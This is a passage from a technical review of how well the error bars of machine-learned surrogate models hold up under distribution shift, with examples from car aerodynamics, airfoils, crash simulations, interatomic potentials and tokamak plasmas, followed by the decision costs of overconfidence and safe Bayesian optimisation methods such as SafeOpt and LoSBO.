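Lawal and colleagues carefully describe the result as no detectable difference. The methods may still differ, because seven datasets are too few to detect anything but very large differences. In the usual follow-up test for comparing every pair of methods, two average ranks would have to differ by about 5.7 places, and the largest observed difference was 3.5. With 70 datasets, 1.8 places would be enough. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) also gives a rule of thumb that the approximation behind the test needs more than ten datasets.

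To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher must first decide how small a difference would not matter. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) explains that an equivalence test then checks whether the data justify rejecting the assumption that the difference is larger than that. *Time for a change* (2016) recommends a Bayesian version, which calculates the probability that the difference is small enough not to matter. The Bayesian test reached a conclusion in all but 51 of 199 classifier comparisons where an ordinary test had found no difference. The 2026 benchmark includes no such analysis.

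The results for individual datasets also make it implausible that the methods perform equally well. On the energy data, the tree-based methods covered at most 4% of the new buildings, while the tuned conformal Gaussian process covered 72%. On the air-quality data, the Gaussian processes covered the least. No method had the best interval score on more than two of the seven datasets, and the model with the best score on the yacht data was still unusable because it covered only 32%. An average ranking is therefore little help to an engineer here, and how the output is likely to behave beyond the data is a better basis for choosing a method. For example, if heating load is known to keep rising with glazing, tree-based methods can be ruled out before running any test.

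## Tests on surrogates for cars, molecules and fusion plasmas

Each model in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues predicted one number from one row of a table. Surrogates used in practice often predict many values at once, such as the pressure at every point on a car or the force on every atom in a crystal. Engineers then combine thousands of these predictions to calculate the quantity they need, such as drag. Error bars that are right for the individual predictions can still be wrong for the final quantity.

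### Cars with a different rear end

Tangsali and colleagues trained three versions of their car surrogate only on fastbacks, each with a different kind of error bar. The Gaussian process version replaces the network's last layer with Gaussian processes that take the network's learned features as inputs. A small extra network adds a residual variance for whatever the surrogate fails to reproduce. The dropout version repeats each prediction 20 times, and the ensemble consists of five networks. The dropout and ensemble versions don't output a residual variance, so their error bars reflect only the disagreement between predictions.

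The researchers work for NVIDIA, which sells processors for training such networks and develops PhysicsNeMo, the software they used to build all three methods. The company benefits if engineers adopt surrogates, although the researchers report many failures.

They ran the tests on 100 new cars of each body style, before and after rescaling the error bars. To rescale them, they used another 100 fastbacks to fit one factor for each of the four predicted quantities (pressure and three components of friction).

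| | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-RMS on fastbacks, before rescaling | 1.25 | 4.27 | 3.05 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals on fastbacks, before rescaling | 90% | 51% | 68% |
| Rescaling factors | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3.6 to 5.0 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| z-RMS on fastbacks, after rescaling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| z-RMS on notchbacks, after rescaling | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| z-RMS on estates, after rescaling | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
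| Coverage of 95% intervals on estates, after rescaling | 91% | 93% | 95% |

The Gaussian process had by far the best error bars before rescaling, but mostly because of its residual variance. The part of its error bar that depends on distance from the training data was only about a tenth as wide as the whole. Without the residual variance, it would have been more overconfident than the other two.

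Rescaling brought all three methods close to ideal calibration on new fastbacks. On estates, the Gaussian process became moderately overconfident, and 9% of the true values fell outside its 95% intervals instead of 5%. The ensemble stayed almost perfectly calibrated. Repeating the training with different random seeds barely changed the results for the Gaussian process and dropout. The researchers did not repeat it for the ensemble.

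### Whether uncertainty grows as fast as error

To see how error bars respond to a new body style, Tangsali and colleagues defined the growth ratio:

$$\text{GR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}/\sigma_{\text{familiar}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{new}}/\text{RMSE}_{\text{familiar}}}$$

Here σ is the average stated standard deviation and RMSE is the typical error. If errors double and error bars widen by 50%, the ratio is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A ratio below 1 means that the error bars widen too little to match the growth in errors. Rescaling cannot change the ratio, because the same factor multiplies σ for both groups and cancels out.

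| | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure error on estates, relative to fastbacks | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Stated uncertainty on estates, relative to fastbacks | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Growth ratio, estates | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Estate more uncertain than a fastback | 72% | 65% | 88% |
| Notchback more uncertain than a fastback | 51% | 45% | 56% |

The ensemble has the lowest growth ratio in the table but the best z-RMS on estates. The two measures can disagree because the growth ratio is calculated from averages over the whole surface and covers only pressure, while the z-RMS compares each error with its own error bar for all four quantities. If an ensemble's error bars widen mainly where its errors grow, its z-RMS can stay close to 1 even if the average error bar widens too little.

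The last two rows of the table show how often a randomly chosen car of the new style had a larger average uncertainty than a randomly chosen fastback. All three methods were close to chance (50%) on notchbacks, so an alarm based on these uncertainties could not have distinguished them from the familiar fastbacks. This did little harm, because pressure errors on notchbacks were only 4% to 5% larger than on fastbacks. Estates were easier to distinguish, especially with the ensemble, but even it gave the fastback the larger uncertainty in about one in eight randomly drawn pairs.

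Within a single car, the error bars were a useful guide to where the predictions were poor. The rank correlation between stated uncertainty and error at different points was 0.73 for the Gaussian process, 0.56 for dropout and 0.55 for the ensemble, and these correlations hardly changed on estate cars. In the estate that the researchers chose as an illustration, both errors and uncertainties were largest near the rear edge of the roof. But the uncertainties helped only modestly in comparing whole cars, which an engineer has to do when able to simulate only some of them.

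### From pressure to drag

A designer usually wants an error bar on drag, and Tangsali and colleagues show why error bars at individual points are not enough to calculate one. Drag is a weighted sum of the pressures and frictions across the surface. If the prediction at point i has error e_i, standard deviation σ_i and weight a_i in the sum, the variance of the drag error is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i a_i e_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i a_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_i,e_j)$$

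The pointwise error bars give only the first term. The second depends on whether errors at different points tend to go in the same direction. Independent errors largely cancel out, but errors add up if the surrogate predicts slightly too much pressure over the whole rear window.

When there are many points, even a weak correlation between their errors makes the drag error bar much wider. For 10,000 points with equal weights and error bars, a correlation of 0.04 between every pair of errors makes it 20 times as wide as if the errors were independent.

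Dropout and ensembles can include the second term because each dropout pass or network predicts a complete pressure field. The engineer can calculate a drag value from each field and use the spread of those values as the error bar. For dropout, the average drag error bar was about 1.1 times as wide as when the points were treated as independent. For the ensemble, it was 15 to 22 times as wide, depending on body style. The ensemble's predictions evidently differed over large areas at once, whereas the differences between dropout passes mostly cancelled out. The Gaussian process version outputs only a variance for each point, so it doesn't allow this calculation.

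Drag predictions with wider error bars were not necessarily less accurate. The relation between stated drag uncertainty and actual drag error was too inconsistent for the researchers to rank the methods. Small changes in the pressure errors can reorder the drag errors, and a bias that affects every car equally creates no differences in error for the uncertainties to track. The drag predictions were still useful for comparing designs. Across repeated training runs of the Gaussian process and dropout versions, the rank correlation between predicted and simulated drag on estate cars was 0.86 to 0.92.

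Engineers can avoid correlated points by measuring errors in drag directly, as Jia and colleagues did for their conformal intervals. But they warn that engineers must still simulate any car that differs greatly from those in the training and calibration data.

### Airfoils at steeper angles

The same NVIDIA team found much worse overconfidence on airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. They trained surrogates on 645 simulations with the airfoil at angles between about −2.5° and 12.5° to the oncoming air, and fitted the rescaling factors to 159 further cases within that range. They then tested the surrogates on 196 cases at angles up to 2.5° below or above it.

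| | Gaussian process | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| z-RMS within the range, before rescaling | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| z-RMS outside the range, after rescaling | 4.66 | 2.05 |
| Growth ratio | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Average relative error within the range | 8.5% | 18.1% |
| Average relative error outside the range | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| Rank correlation of uncertainty and error outside the range | 0.68 | 0.63 |

If the errors were normally distributed around zero, 95% intervals would contain about a third of the true values at a z-RMS of 4.66 and about two thirds at 2.05. Yet both methods had looked nearly calibrated within the training range, even before rescaling. Dropout declined less, but its predictions were already poor on familiar angles and had less room to get worse.

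The growth ratio accounts for only part of the Gaussian process's overconfidence. If every error bar had been too narrow by the same proportion, a ratio of 0.70 would give a z-RMS of about 1.4. The observed z-RMS was higher, which suggests that errors grew most where the stated uncertainty was small.

The results for cars and airfoils probably differ for a physical reason. An estate differs from a fastback mainly at the rear, so air flows over much of its surface as it does over a fastback. Changing an airfoil's angle, however, can alter the flow all around it.

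The Gaussian process's uncertainty nevertheless distinguished the new angles well from familiar ones. The distance-based part of the uncertainty was higher for a case outside the range than for a familiar case 91% of the time. For the total uncertainty, this fell to 85%, because the total includes the residual variance, which is not designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. An engineer could therefore have used the uncertainty as a warning at angles where the surrogate's intervals were badly wrong.

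How well a method flags unfamiliar inputs depends on its settings. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested five methods on a surrogate for molecular simulations of flowing liquids. The unfamiliar inputs came from a calmer part of the same flow, from a different flow between two plates, and from random noise. How well one of the methods, a Gaussian process, separated these from familiar inputs depended strongly on its length scale. The researchers picked the length scale that separated them best, which an engineer cannot do without already having the unfamiliar inputs. Even then, the Gaussian process was more uncertain about the orderly flow between plates than about the noise.

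### Crash simulations with familiar designs

Tangsali and colleagues also found a failure when they had not deliberately shifted the inputs. Their third surrogate predicts how a car's structure deforms during the first 125 milliseconds of a crash. The 150 simulated designs differ only in the thickness of 33 parts, each within 20% of its normal value. The researchers trained the surrogate on 135 designs, used eight to choose a version of the network and rescale the error bars, and kept seven for testing.

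For points around the driver and front passenger, the rescaled error bars looked good on average. The Gaussian process had a z-RMS of 0.99, and its 95% intervals contained 93% of the true displacements. But in two of the seven test runs, the structure mostly sprang back after the impact, and the surrogate's errors were 3.54 times as large as in the other five. The error bars were the same size in both groups, with a stated standard deviation of about 50 mm. Given an overall typical error of 59.5 mm, that ratio implies errors of roughly 29 mm in the easier runs and 102 mm in the harder ones.

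Dropout was about twice as accurate, but its error bars were even less informative about which runs were hard to predict. Its errors were 1.77 times as large on the same two runs, while its rescaled error bars were 17% narrower. Seven runs are too few to show how often this happens. Still, the designs lay within the range of the training data, so a check for unusual inputs might not have caught the problem either. A small change in thickness can apparently change how a structure responds.

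### How a simulation of atoms wanders off

A car surrogate predicts the airflow around shapes that a designer has chosen, whereas an interatomic potential's own predictions determine its next inputs. In a molecular dynamics simulation, the potential predicts the force on every atom, the computer uses those forces to move the atoms a tiny distance, and the potential predicts the forces again. This cycle often repeats hundreds of thousands of times.

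A simulation that uses a machine-learned potential can reach arrangements of atoms that are missing from the training data. If each step had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to one, and the steps were independent, a simulation of 100,000 steps would reach one with a probability of 63%. Errors in the potential can make this more likely. Forces push atoms towards lower energy, so if the potential wrongly gives an impossible arrangement a low energy, the simulation will tend to move towards it. *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials With Physics-Informed Pretraining* (2026) notes that it may be impossible for training data to cover every arrangement a simulation explores, and that potentials can behave unphysically far from that data.

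This error can go unnoticed. The program continues to produce forces, and the total energy can stay constant, which is a standard check, because the atoms move according to the predicted forces even if those are wrong. Researchers also usually report averages over many steps, which can hide a few strange arrangements of atoms. To find the error, they would have to repeat some steps with the slow quantum-mechanical calculation that they use the potential to avoid. Many therefore use disagreement within an ensemble as a warning.

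### Ensembles that agree on the wrong energy

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested that warning on carbon. They used 90% of a set of 4,788 atomic arrangements from diamond, graphite, and single- and double-layer graphene for training. They built four ensembles of 100 models each. The models differed in their resampled training data in one ensemble, their dropout patterns in another, their random starting weights in the third, and when in training they were saved in the fourth.

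Energy errors on held-out arrangements were 6 to 9 meV per atom, hardly larger than on the training data. The stated uncertainties were mostly similar in size to the errors, although the ensemble trained on resampled data was often overconfident about forces.

The researchers then stretched and compressed perfect crystals and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical ones. As the spacing between atoms moved away from the training data, the uncertainty rose at first, but more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensembles and in diamond, graphite and graphene. For graphite and graphene, the researchers had to change the spacing by up to 20% to see it.

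Diamond was the worst case, with most of the true energies more than one stated standard deviation from the prediction. When the researchers stretched the crystal, the predicted energy flattened out instead of rising, as if diamond barely resisted being pulled apart. The training data contained 759 arrangements of diamond, but the surroundings of the atoms in the test crystals hardly overlapped with them. A test crystal can therefore differ greatly from the training data even when the data include the same material.

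An alarm that sounds when disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold could miss the most extreme arrangements. It might still catch a simulation on its way to them if it checked every step and the disagreement peaked above the threshold. That protection would be lost if the simulation started in the extreme region or the alarm checked only occasionally.

Kurniawan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the network's units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. Far from the data, these outputs stay at their limits, so the predictions stop responding to the input and the disagreement stops growing. In strongly compressed graphene, the last layer's outputs were at their limits when the uncertainty was low. But they were also at their limits near the normal spacing, within the training data, so this cannot be the whole explanation. SchNet, a potential with a different architecture, was also overconfident,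 and its uncertainty sometimes levelled off.

Raising the dropout rate widened the error bars, but only by making the models cruder. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve. Under compression, changing the rate had little effect on the error or the uncertainty.

### Knowing which molecules to trust

The carbon experiments tested potentials far from their training data. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found that disagreement between models can be a poor guide to their error even on ordinary held-out molecules. Across 3.76 million molecules, the spread of four AIMNet2 potentials had a rank correlation of only 0.229 with the energy errors.

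They also used the spread to sort the molecules into reliable and unreliable halves, counting an error below 1.64 kcal/mol as reliable. This classified 57.6% of the molecules correctly, while calling every molecule reliable would have been correct for 60%.

That comparison somewhat understates how well the ensemble did. Because predictions were reliable for 60% of the molecules, labelling a random half as unreliable would be right only 50% of the time, so the spread did carry some information. The researchers also divided the spread by the square root of the number of atoms but apparently did not adjust the errors in the same way, which may have weakened the correlation.

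Their alternative, PROBE, is a small network that takes the potential's internal features and predicts whether the error will be above or below the threshold. It was right for 71.6% of the molecules. It was right 93.2% of the time when it gave either answer a probability of at least 90%, which it did for 24% of the molecules. PROBE has an advantage over the ensemble because it learns from molecules with known errors, but this means it needs labelled data. Mehdi and colleagues also expect it to do worse on chemical environments absent from training. They tested it only on energies, not on the forces that drive a simulation.

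Results on unfamiliar materials are worse. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) compares three uncertainty estimates for a general-purpose potential, MACE-MP-0, on seven collections of structures. In one version of the test, 11 of the 21 rank correlations between uncertainty and error were negative, and the highest was 0.40. An engineer who checked the most uncertain predictions first would often have done no better than picking at random.

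### From one tokamak to another

Fusion researchers face an especially clear case of distribution shift because they need predictions for machines that do not exist yet. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate for two tokamaks, Alcator C-Mod (a past experiment at MIT) and SPARC (a new machine from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which funded the work).

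Tokamak operators often stretch the plasma vertically, which makes it prone to drift up or down into the wall. The surrogate predicts the growth rate of this drift. At a rate of 100 per second, a small displacement doubles about every seven milliseconds unless the control system counters it. A physics code takes about three minutes to calculate the rate for one plasma state, while the surrogate takes 35 milliseconds on one processor core.

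The data consisted of 10,162 plasma states reconstructed from C-Mod experiments and 8,734 synthetic ones for SPARC. When the researchers divided the data, they kept all states from the same experiment or simulated scenario together. They based the error bars on the spread of five networks' predictions, without rescaling. Because there were so few networks, they calculated the intervals from Student's t distribution. For five networks, its 95% range is 42% wider than that of a normal distribution. The extra width may be one reason the raw intervals did better than those of the car ensemble.

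| Test cases | Calibration error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 0.031 | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| SPARC, all | 0.047 | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| SPARC, extreme shapes or pressures | 0.089 | 81.4% | 88.7% |

The calibration error is the coverage curve's average distance from the diagonal, so an error of 0.089 is about nine percentage points. In the last row, the 95% intervals missed more than twice as many values as intended. The researchers call this the extrapolation region, but their training data came from the same SPARC library and probably included some similar states.

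The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The 1,310 SPARC test cases came from only 63 scenarios. If all the cases in a scenario succeeded or failed together, the standard error of the 92.3% figure would be 3.4 percentage points.

The stated uncertainty was useful for ranking the test cases by likely error. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the lowest uncertainty and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the highest.

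In a harder test, the researchers trained the surrogate on C-Mod alone and tested it on SPARC states whose overall parameters were similar to C-Mod's. The average error was 18.7 per second, 2.3 times as large as with training on both machines, and the average stated uncertainty was 24.3 per second, 3.2 times as large. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 24.3 would have an average size of 19.4, close to the observed 18.7, so the error bars were about the right size overall. This is a better result than for the cars or airfoils, but it applies only to the part of SPARC's range that resembles C-Mod. An alarm based on the uncertainty flagged only 67% of these states, although the surrogate had not been trained on any SPARC data.

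For a control system, missed dangers matter more than average errors. The researchers measured how often the surrogate predicted a growth rate below 100 per second when the physics code gave a higher one. After training on both machines, the surrogate made this mistake for 2.2% of the fast-growing C-Mod cases and 5.8% of the SPARC ones. It reported raised uncertainty for most of these misses, but not for 11% of the SPARC misses. About one in 160 fast-growing SPARC plasmas would therefore have looked safe, with no clear warning.

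Even a correct warning leaves the operator with few options. The physics code is too slow to run while the plasma is moving. A simpler model takes about a millisecond, but it tends to underestimate the growth rate of the most unstable plasmas. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the surrogate should be used only for advice, alongside an independent safety monitor.

### Errors in the solver itself

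All the fusion results, for both C-Mod and SPARC, measure agreement with the physics code, not with real plasmas. The code uses a linear approximation, and the researchers excluded the last five milliseconds before the plasma lost its outer boundary, when that approximation is no longer valid. The error bars also do not account for errors in the reconstructed plasma states or in the model of the vessel.

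Other fusion surrogates, such as the one Vakhshouri tested, have the same limitation. *ELMO* (2026), which describes a Gaussian process surrogate for the plasma's edge, reports calibration only within the simulated range and warns against relying on the surrogate's error bars outside that range.

Researchers can check predictions for molecules and materials against reality more easily, because experimental data are plentiful. In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual error bars for interatomic potentials cover only the difference from a quantum-mechanical calculation, which is itself approximate. They trained five potentials on different versions of that calculation. They then fitted a distribution over weighted combinations of the five so that its spread matched the errors measured against experiments on 222 molecules and 44 solids.

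They tested the result on the density and structure of liquids, which they had not used for fitting. The predictions were about as accurate as those based on the best of the quantum-mechanical methods, and the spread helped to show how reliable they were. However, the researchers removed some outliers before fitting, including cases far outside the potentials' training data, so the error bars offer little protection against the kind of failure that Kurniawan's team found in compressed carbon.

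### Where the ranking survives

Error bars can fail in size, in ranking or in both, and the remedy depends on which it is.

| Test | Size of the error bars | Ranking of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Estate cars | slightly too narrow | good within a car, modest between cars |
| Airfoils at new angles | far too narrow | good within the flow field |
| Crash runs | about right on average | missed the two worst runs |
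| Stretched and compressed carbon | too narrow | uncertainty can fall as error grows |
| SPARC at the extremes | somewhat too narrow | useful across all test cases |

On the airfoils, the stated uncertainties were still largest for the worst predictions, so a few simulations at the new angles could have supplied a better scale factor, as for the deep ensembles in the benchmark. No single factor works for the carbon potentials. One large enough for a strongly compressed crystal would make the error bars uselessly wide at normal spacing, and the most extreme arrangements could still have narrower error bars than moderate ones. The engineer then needs either new training data or a different signal, such as distance from the existing training data.

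The crash surrogate was well calibrated on average and its inputs resembled its training data, so neither rescaling nor a distance alarm addresses the problem. An engineer would first have to find out which designs spring back.

Checking the ranking requires simulations under the new conditions, and more of them if uncertainty and error are only weakly correlated. If the two are unrelated, the standard error of their rank correlation over n independent cases is about 1/√(n − 1), or 0.19 for 30 cases. Thirty simulations would therefore usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.6. An engineer would need about 80 to have an even chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the 0.229 that Mehdi and colleagues measured.

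## Simulated decisions: what overconfidence costs when an action cannot be undone

Overconfidence does harm when someone acts on it. Suppose an engineer approves a design if its predicted stress is three stated standard deviations below a safety limit. If the errors are normally distributed and the stated standard deviation is correct, the probability that the true stress exceeds the limit is about 0.13%. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, the margin is only 1.5 true standard deviations and the probability is 6.7%, about 50 times higher.

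A larger margin lowers the risk, but it also makes the stated risk more misleading:

| Margin, in stated σ | Risk if σ is correct | Risk if the true σ is twice as large | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 50 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 720 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.6% | 22,000 |

Engineers choose the largest margins for the most dangerous failures, so a mistake in σ distorts those risk estimates the most.

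### When overconfidence changes a decision

Let an action bring a gain g if it succeeds and a loss L if it fails, and let waiting bring nothing. Acting is better than waiting if

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{g}{g+L},$$

where p is the probability of failure. The table shows what happens to an engineer who believes that the risk is 0.13% when it is really 6.7%, with gains and losses in units of g:

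| Loss from failure | Highest acceptable risk | Engineer's decision | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | act | +0.6 |
| 100 | 1% | act | −5.7 |
| 500 | 0.2% | act | −32.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | wait | 0 |

Overconfidence makes no difference in the top and bottom rows, because the engineer would make the same decision with the correct σ. It does harm when the highest acceptable risk lies between the stated risk and the true risk, and the gap between those two risks widens as overconfidence grows.

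### When failure ends the system

If an engineer can repair the system, L is the cost of the repair. If failure destroys the system, L also includes the value of everything it would have produced later. An action with a true risk of 6.7% that was worth taking when failure meant a repair costing 5 is not worth taking when failure means losing 100.

When the first failure ends the system, the engineer also loses the chance to learn from repeated failures that σ is wrong. With a true risk of 6.7% per action, a system that could be repaired would fail twice within about 30 actions on average. If the risk were really 0.13%, the chance of two or more failures in 30 actions would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the engineer would soon know that σ was wrong. If the failures are independent, a system that cannot be repaired has an 87% chance of surviving 100 actions at a risk of 0.13% per action. At 6.7%,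 the chance is 0.1%, and the system completes only about 14 actions on average.

The engineer therefore has to allow for doubt about σ in advance. Suppose there is a 90% chance that σ is correct and a 10% chance that it should be twice as large. The overall risk at a margin of three standard deviations is then 0.79%, and most of it comes from the possibility that σ is too small. To bring the risk back to 0.13%, the engineer needs a margin of 4.4 standard deviations.

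Waiting can also help if the engineer uses the time to check whether σ is correct. When a failure means a loss of 100, acting immediately is worth 0.20 on average. Checking first, and acting only if σ is correct, is worth 0.78, so the check itself is worth up to 0.57. The check is worth far less when the loss is only 5, because the engineer would act either way.

The rock around buried nuclear waste must isolate it for a million years, and GeoLog's *A leap of faith* describes a wrong guess as catastrophic and irreversible. The article reports on surrogate models by Degen and colleagues (2025) that predict stress in the rock so quickly that tens of thousands of runs can replace one slow simulation. At Nördlich Lägern, a possible site in Switzerland, the greatest stress depended more on the stiff rock around the clay layer than on the clay that would hold the waste. Engineers can use that result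 to decide what to measure before they bury anything. When the researchers varied the thickness of the layers, the surrogate lost accuracy where layers met, and they corrected this by reformulating the problem.

### Trying only what looks safe

Some systems have to be tuned by experiment, even though a bad setting could damage them. Safe Bayesian optimisation does this with a surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, and tries only settings that the surrogate indicates are safe. In SafeOpt, the best-known version, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, the engineer supplies at least one safe setting to start from. The program then repeats these steps:

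1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far.
2. Calculate a cautious estimate, μ(x) − βσ(x), for each setting x, and use it to work out which settings stay above the safety threshold h.
3. Among those settings, find the ones that might be the best or might show that further settings are safe, and try the most uncertain.

A larger β makes the program more cautious. If a setting has a predicted value of 5, a σ of 1 and a threshold of 2, then β = 2 gives a cautious estimate of 3, which is above the threshold, so the program may try the setting. With β = 10, the estimate falls to −5 and the program is not allowed to try it.

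In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretically correct β with a convenient value, typically 2, 3 or 4. They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions of one input. For each function they generated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy observations and gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel. On average, the function left the interval at one or more inputs in 27% of the datasets. The rate varied so widely between functions that β = 2 must have failed almost always for some and almost never for others. The test was hard because three quarters of the range they checked lay outside the region containing the observations.

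An interval that is wrong somewhere leads to an unsafe trial only if the program tries a setting there. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions:

| Choice of β | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, worst function | Runs that could not start exploring | Share of possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 2% | 89% |
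| Formula, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3% | 89% |
| Formula, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30% | 82% |
| Formula, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68% | 77% |

On the worst function, the shortcut led to unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, while the valid bound led to none. But the valid bound also kept nearly a third of its runs from ever getting beyond their starting point.

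### The bound and what it assumes

The formula in the table is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\,\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}$$

B is an upper limit on ‖f‖, the norm that measures how sharply the function varies. R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance in the Gaussian process, and K_t is the covariance matrix of the settings tried so far. The first term covers the function's variation and the second covers the noise. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain the function at every setting and after every trial. An ordinary 95% interval gives a much weaker guarantee, which applies to one setting at a time. With B = 10, the intervals are at least five times as wide as with β = 2.

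The guarantee holds only if the function has a finite norm for the chosen kernel and B is a correct upper limit on that norm. Mathematicians have many ways to express the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues know of none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number for B. Choosing a high B to be cautious doesn't solve the problem either, since raising it from 10 to 20 more than doubled the number of runs that could not start.

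The norm also depends on the kernel, so a value of B that is correct for one length scale can be wrong for another. With a length scale four times too long, the formula no longer prevented unsafe trials. The researchers' figures for this test are inconsistent, because they report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43%, for the worst function. When every function has the same number of runs, the overall rate cannot exceed the rate for the worst function. The decimal point may be misplaced, since an overall rate of 1.257% would fit, but this is a guess.

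Simulations like these can measure failure rates that nobody could measure on hardware, because an unsafe trial does no damage and the researchers know the true function. The rates depend on what the researchers chose to simulate: functions with a norm of 10, a single input, and a threshold that made part of the range unsafe. The 28.62% shows that the shortcut can fail badly even when the kernel is right, but it does not predict how often a real machine would fail. A trial just below the threshold also counts the same as one far below it, so an engineer has to supply the loss L separately.

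### Limiting the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the norm. Their method, LoSBO, assumes that the function changes by at most L_s per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant) and that the noise never exceeds E. If a trial at x returns the value y, another setting x′ is certain to be safe when

$$y - E - L_s\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \ge h.$$

For example, if a trial returns 5, the noise is at most 0.5, the slope is at most 2 and the threshold is 3, every setting within 0.75 of the one tried is safe. The method still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but an error in the kernel can only slow the search. In the simulations, this method had no unsafe trials, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs, and achieved 91% of the possible improvement.

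Those results depend on a correct slope limit, which the researchers calculated from the true function and then raised by 10%. An engineer would not know the true function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving the limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, but *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cautions that finding one is not trivial. Estimating the limit from experiments is circular, because the limit is needed to keep those experiments safe. Still, engineers can judge whether a slope limit is plausible more easily than whether a norm is.

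In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) used the method on a real Opel Astra to tune the program that steers the car along a planned path, at up to about 55 km/h. A setting counted as unsafe if the car strayed more than two metres from the path or turned too sharply after a simulated disturbance. They took the slope limits from expert knowledge and simulations. The steering score improved by 70% in 15 trials with one parameter and by 28% in 13 trials with three parameters. None of the trials was unsafe, but a version of SafeOpt had no unsafe trials in their simulations either, so the absence of failures does not show that the slope limits kept the car safe.

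Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, object that engineers usually don't know the slope limit either. Their method draws many random functions that agree with the data so far and uses their highest and lowest values at each setting as the ends of the interval. It can handle functions with sudden jumps, which have no slope limit. They used it to tune a Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced on a rotating arm, and none of the 20 trials was unsafe. As they configured it, the method guaranteed only a 90% chance of safety per trial, which would allow an average of two unsafe trials in 20. That guarantee holds only if the real function behaves like one of the random ones.

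Both hardware tests were small. If the trials were independent, 28 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 10% per trial, and 20 would rule out only rates above about 14%.

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tuned six settings of an electric motor's controller with a method that relies on Gaussian process intervals. The method crossed safety thresholds 39 times in five runs of 100 trials on the motor, after never crossing one in simulations. Most of these violations involved thresholds for acceptable performance, and the researchers saw no damaging behaviour under the hard limit on the control signal, which protects the motor from excessive current. But the method had treated the performance thresholds as safety limits too, so the violations suggest that its intervals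 were too narrow. The researchers advise combining the method with physical interlocks and emergency shutdown on safety-critical machines.

### Accepting a fixed number of failures

A different approach makes no assumption about the function. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, let the engineer choose a tolerable share of unsafe trials, α, and adjust β after every trial. The program keeps a running total Δ and updates it by

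$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha').$$

Here err_t is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets the speed of adjustment, and α′ is slightly stricter than α. The program then chooses β so that a normally distributed value falls within β standard deviations of its mean with probability Δ. For example, β is 0.67 when Δ = 0.5 and 1.96 when Δ = 0.95. When Δ reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the program returns to the settings the engineer supplied as safe.

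If the program gets noise-free feedback on whether each trial was safe, the share of unsafe trials never exceeds α over the planned number of trials, whatever the function looks like. With noisy feedback, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability. An engineer who plans 100 trials and sets α to 10% must accept up to ten unsafe ones. That may be acceptable for a motor that shuts itself off, but the method cannot protect a system that the first failure would destroy, because it learns from failures.

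### Why the chosen design disappoints

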